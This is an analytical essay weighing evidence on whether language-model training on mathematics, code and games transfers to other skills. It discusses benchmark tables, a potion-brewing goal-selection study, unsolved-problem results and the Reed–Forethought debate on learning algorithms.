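Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. That conclusion is probably too strong. A language model gives almost any sequence of words some probability, so whether the base model can already produce a solution depends on how many attempts it gets. They acknowledge this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is still a realistic number. But someone without an answer key can't tell which of 1,024 solutions is correct, so for them a model that is right half the time has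 a useful ability that the base model lacks.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's solutions, had a different effect. A small model trained on solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model however many attempts each had. This favours the general-data view, since the small model learned methods from better data that it apparently did not learn from practice alone. However, DeepSeek-R1 had improved through reinforcement learning, so some of that data came from a larger model's practice.

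The main experiments used fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and can't show what much longer training would do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, which could give a model the early successes that training needs. A model that gets each step of a four-step problem right 10% of the time will solve the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 70%, it will solve the problem 24% of the time, often enough for training to improve it further.

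The model would then solve problems that it could not solve in practice before. It might do this only by combining old skills, but Einstein's argument for packets of light also combined ideas he already had.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-weight model on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's step-by-step solutions that reached correct answers. Another learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage each copy got right on a selection of tests.

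| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Other mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
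| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index,

transfer = average relative gain in other subjects / average relative gain in mathematics

The reported figure for reinforcement learning is 79.6% across science, programming, planning and medicine. It is that high mainly because of planning, where the relative gain was 511%, compared with 35% in science, 37% in programming and 7% in medicine. Without the planning test, the same formula gives about 15%.

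The higher score on the planning test probably has little to do with planning ability. Most of its questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so random guessing should score well above the base model's 10.7%. The base model must often have failed to answer in the required form, which both kinds of training could have corrected. Similarly, the imitation copy's 2.3% on spotting made-up answers probably doesn't mean it had lost that much knowledge. Huan and colleagues found that imitation made models reason at length even when a task didn't need it, which may have spoiled simple answers.

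The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are better evidence of transfer, and they count against a strict version of the coverage reading. But the model had already learned about science and programming in pretraining, so the experiment shows only that practice in mathematics can help a model use what it already knows about other subjects.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found that reinforcement learning generally transferred better than imitation. One likely reason is that a model practising on its own attempts doesn't have to change much. The trained and base models ranked the tokens in the trained models' answers about one place apart on average after reinforcement learning, but nearly eleven places apart for one of the imitation models. These findings and those of Yue and colleagues suggest that imitation can teach more new methods but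 may damage other skills, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model could already do.

*SPIRAL* (2025) tested transfer from a more distant task by training language models to play simple games against themselves. One was Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. If the pot holds three chips, including the opponent's bet, and calling costs one chip, then calling is profitable on average when the opponent is bluffing more than a quarter of the time. Probability problems use the same kind of calculation. A model with 4 billion weights that practised only this game improved by more than 8 percentage points on mathematics tests.

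That effect is surprisingly large, given that chess lessons do almost nothing for children's mathematics. But a base model can improve in ways that children usually don't need to, for example by learning to finish a solution and state the answer clearly. A comparison with a model trained only to do these two things would show how much of the gain came from reasoning.

### When learners choose their own tasks

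In all these experiments, researchers chose what the models practised, but people also decide for themselves what to learn. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models chose goals in a game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions required two or four ingredients in a particular order, and some recipes shared a hidden structure.

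Players had 144 turns to try any of the six potions. They then took a surprise test on all six and on two new potions whose recipes they could work out from the others. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models, which played a text version.

| Average percentage correct | While learning | Test on the six potions | Test on the new potions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 40 | 64 | 15 |
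| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 99 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 22 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68 | 19 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | 26 | 17 | 4 |

All five models did worse than people on the new potions, though the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur. Most of the models hadn't learned enough about the original six potions to have a fair chance at the new ones. GPT-5 usually found one potion it could make and kept making it, so it scored high during the game but learned little.

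Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better test of transfer because it learned nearly all the original recipes. But it scored only 9% on the new potions, about what guessing would produce on a two-ingredient recipe. People scored higher despite knowing fewer recipes than Gemini, though at least half of them got every new-potion question wrong. The game is therefore weak evidence that people are much better at such inferences, and stronger evidence that most of these models explored less than people did.

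GPT-5 ran with very little reasoning, but asking it to think step by step raised its score on the new potions to only 5%. The later GPT-5.4, which played on a web page as the people had, scored 3%. Molinaro and colleagues didn't tell people or models to prepare for a test, so repeating an easy potion was a reasonable way to succeed in the game. Astra did much better on the ARC games, whose scoring rewarded players for finding out how each game worked. The older models' low scores may reflect a lack of incentive to explore more than a lack of ability.

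### Problems that nobody has solved

A model that solves an unsolved mathematical problem is unlikely to be repeating an answer from its training data. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 such problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them in a run with a fixed budget.

Most mathematicians would probably solve none of these problems, so a 3% success rate is better than it sounds. The model can't have learned the two answers in training unless someone had already published a proof that was overlooked. It may still have learned the methods, or been trained on a proof of a very similar result, but outsiders can't search its training data to find out.

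In a much larger example, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even a valid Lean proof shows only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. Mathematicians still have to decide whether that statement matches the claim in the paper, and whether the result is new or interesting. The total of 722 isn't a success rate, and comparing it with Astra's two solutions means little because the problems were different.

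These results are evidence against the idea that models can only repeat solutions they have read. They are much weaker evidence that a skill reaches other domains. Mathematics is one of the fields developers train models in most, and success there doesn't show that a model could quickly learn a field it was trained in less.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on a task that is harder for a computer to check. They gave research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents handled the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both sets of results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on one of the questions.

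We would expect this pattern if training improves work that a program can check more than it improves research judgement. But there are only two cases, and the authors may have preferred research that resembled their own. The answers weren't public, so the questions were new to the models. But the models had probably read a great deal of other machine-learning research, so the questions weren't far from what they knew.

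### Buying practice one task at a time

AI companies' spending on training material suggests that they don't expect enough transfer from mathematics and code. According to Patel, companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings or produce market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and set marking criteria. He puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year.

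In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng describes similar work on simulated environments in which models practise narrow tasks, such as using a web browser. He thinks models generalise to a limited extent, while people generalise to a far wider range of tasks from much less practice. He expects that limited generalisation and piecemeal improvements to keep progress rapid.

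In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) makes the stronger argument, close to the coverage reading, that AI systems become good at particular things by getting to practise them, not by accumulating a single general ability. His main example is Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Mechanize says an engineer spends about a week building each environment to correct a particular failure in a leading model.

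This spending shows that transfer alone doesn't make models as reliable as developers want, but it doesn't show that little transfer occurs. A company might pay to raise a model's accuracy on tax returns from 80% to 98% even if the model had reached 80% without practicing on them. Patel himself points out that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, so buying examples of a common task may be worthwhile even when the model already does it fairly well.

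Patel also argues that data must be driving progress because, according to Epoch AI, openly available models are only about four months behind the best private ones. Competitors can train on a leading model's answers, but they can't copy its developer's training tricks as easily. But if a better algorithm helped the leading model find good solutions, the answers competitors train on would include those solutions too. Fast copying therefore doesn't show whether the original improvement came from data or from the algorithm.

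Reed's best argument is that describing a task is different from doing it. The internet contains a great deal of code, which is the product of programming, but its text about negotiating with investors or running for office is mostly advice and commentary. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Reed's claim that models improve at what they practise explains why they might do especially well at programming, but he underrates transfer between tasks that a program can check. The model that Huan and colleagues trained only on mathematics got better at programming, which his claim, taken literally, would not predict.

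### Can a better algorithm avoid the need for practice?

Forethought accepts that reinforcement learning still seems to generalise fairly poorly, but distinguishes between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, even though a network that has learned only chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, yet people use it to study string theory. An algorithm that learns efficiently from digital tasks should therefore work on other jobs.

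The distinction is a good one, but the first two examples don't show that efficiency carries over. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games, and transformers usually need a lot of data for each new use. These algorithms are general in that they can learn many things, which is compatible with the coverage reading. Forethought's argument requires an algorithm that can learn many things from little data.

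Programs that learn from very little data often do so because their assumptions suit the task, as CompressARC's suit the ARC puzzles. A method could likewise learn mathematics and code efficiently because of assumptions that don't help with managing a shop.

Human learning is therefore Forethought's strongest example, though it is slightly less impressive than it looks, because people designed textbooks, notation and most modern jobs for human learners. It still shows that one learning algorithm can learn efficiently in many domains that did not shape its evolution, at least after a childhood of varied experience.

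Reed doubts that AI researchers working inside a data centre could find such an algorithm. He argues that they would need a varied set of real problems, as evolution had, to judge whether one algorithm was better than another. Forethought's answer is to develop a method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones. For example, researchers could develop it on mathematics and programming, then see how quickly it learns the online game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and complicated government computer systems. They would repeat this until they found a method that transferred well.

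This is a reasonable answer to the claim that researchers couldn't compare algorithms. AI companies can measure transfer directly, which evolution couldn't do. But, as in the experiments with small models, the number of tasks probably matters less than how they differ. Digital tasks can cover thousands of subjects and still all have clear goals, fast feedback and the option to start again.

Many jobs don't provide quick and accurate feedback. A manager may not discover for a year that she hired the wrong person, and even then she may not know whether someone else would have done better. The explorers at Cooper's Creek had a similar problem with nardoo. An algorithm that researchers selected for learning from quick and accurate feedback might do badly in such cases.

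Even in programming, automatic graders can be unreliable. Reed cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. Researchers who relied on those graders could choose an algorithm because it produces solutions the graders accept, even if maintainers would reject many of them. Forethought partly addresses this by including some real tasks in its tests. It also notes that AI companies can observe real AI research as it happens. Its plan therefore needs some varied real experience, though far less than separate training for every job would need.

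Forethought describes another difficulty in the early stages. The systems looking for the new algorithm would still learn inefficiently. They understand transformers partly because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs about them. If they invent a replacement, no such material will exist, and they may become worse at AI research just as they make an important discovery. Forethought thinks they could write their own training material, which would slow progress but not stop it. That seems possible, but a system that barely understands a new method may write poor explanations of it.

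If the search succeeded, collecting enough data for common jobs might be fairly easy. Forethought calculates that a thousand people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience. A learner as efficient as a person would need only a small part of that. Reed replies that some necessary information, such as how customers will respond to a product that nobody has sold, doesn't exist until someone acts. Recordings of past work can't supply it, but a human newcomer lacks it too and has to try things out.

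In a fair test, researchers would develop a learning algorithm using only mathematics and code, stop changing it, and then compare how much practice it and a group of people needed to learn an unfamiliar accounting system. If the algorithm needed no more practice than the people did, and the same happened with several other kinds of work, this would be strong evidence against Reed. Testing it on hiring or drug development would take much longer because some of the results would take years.
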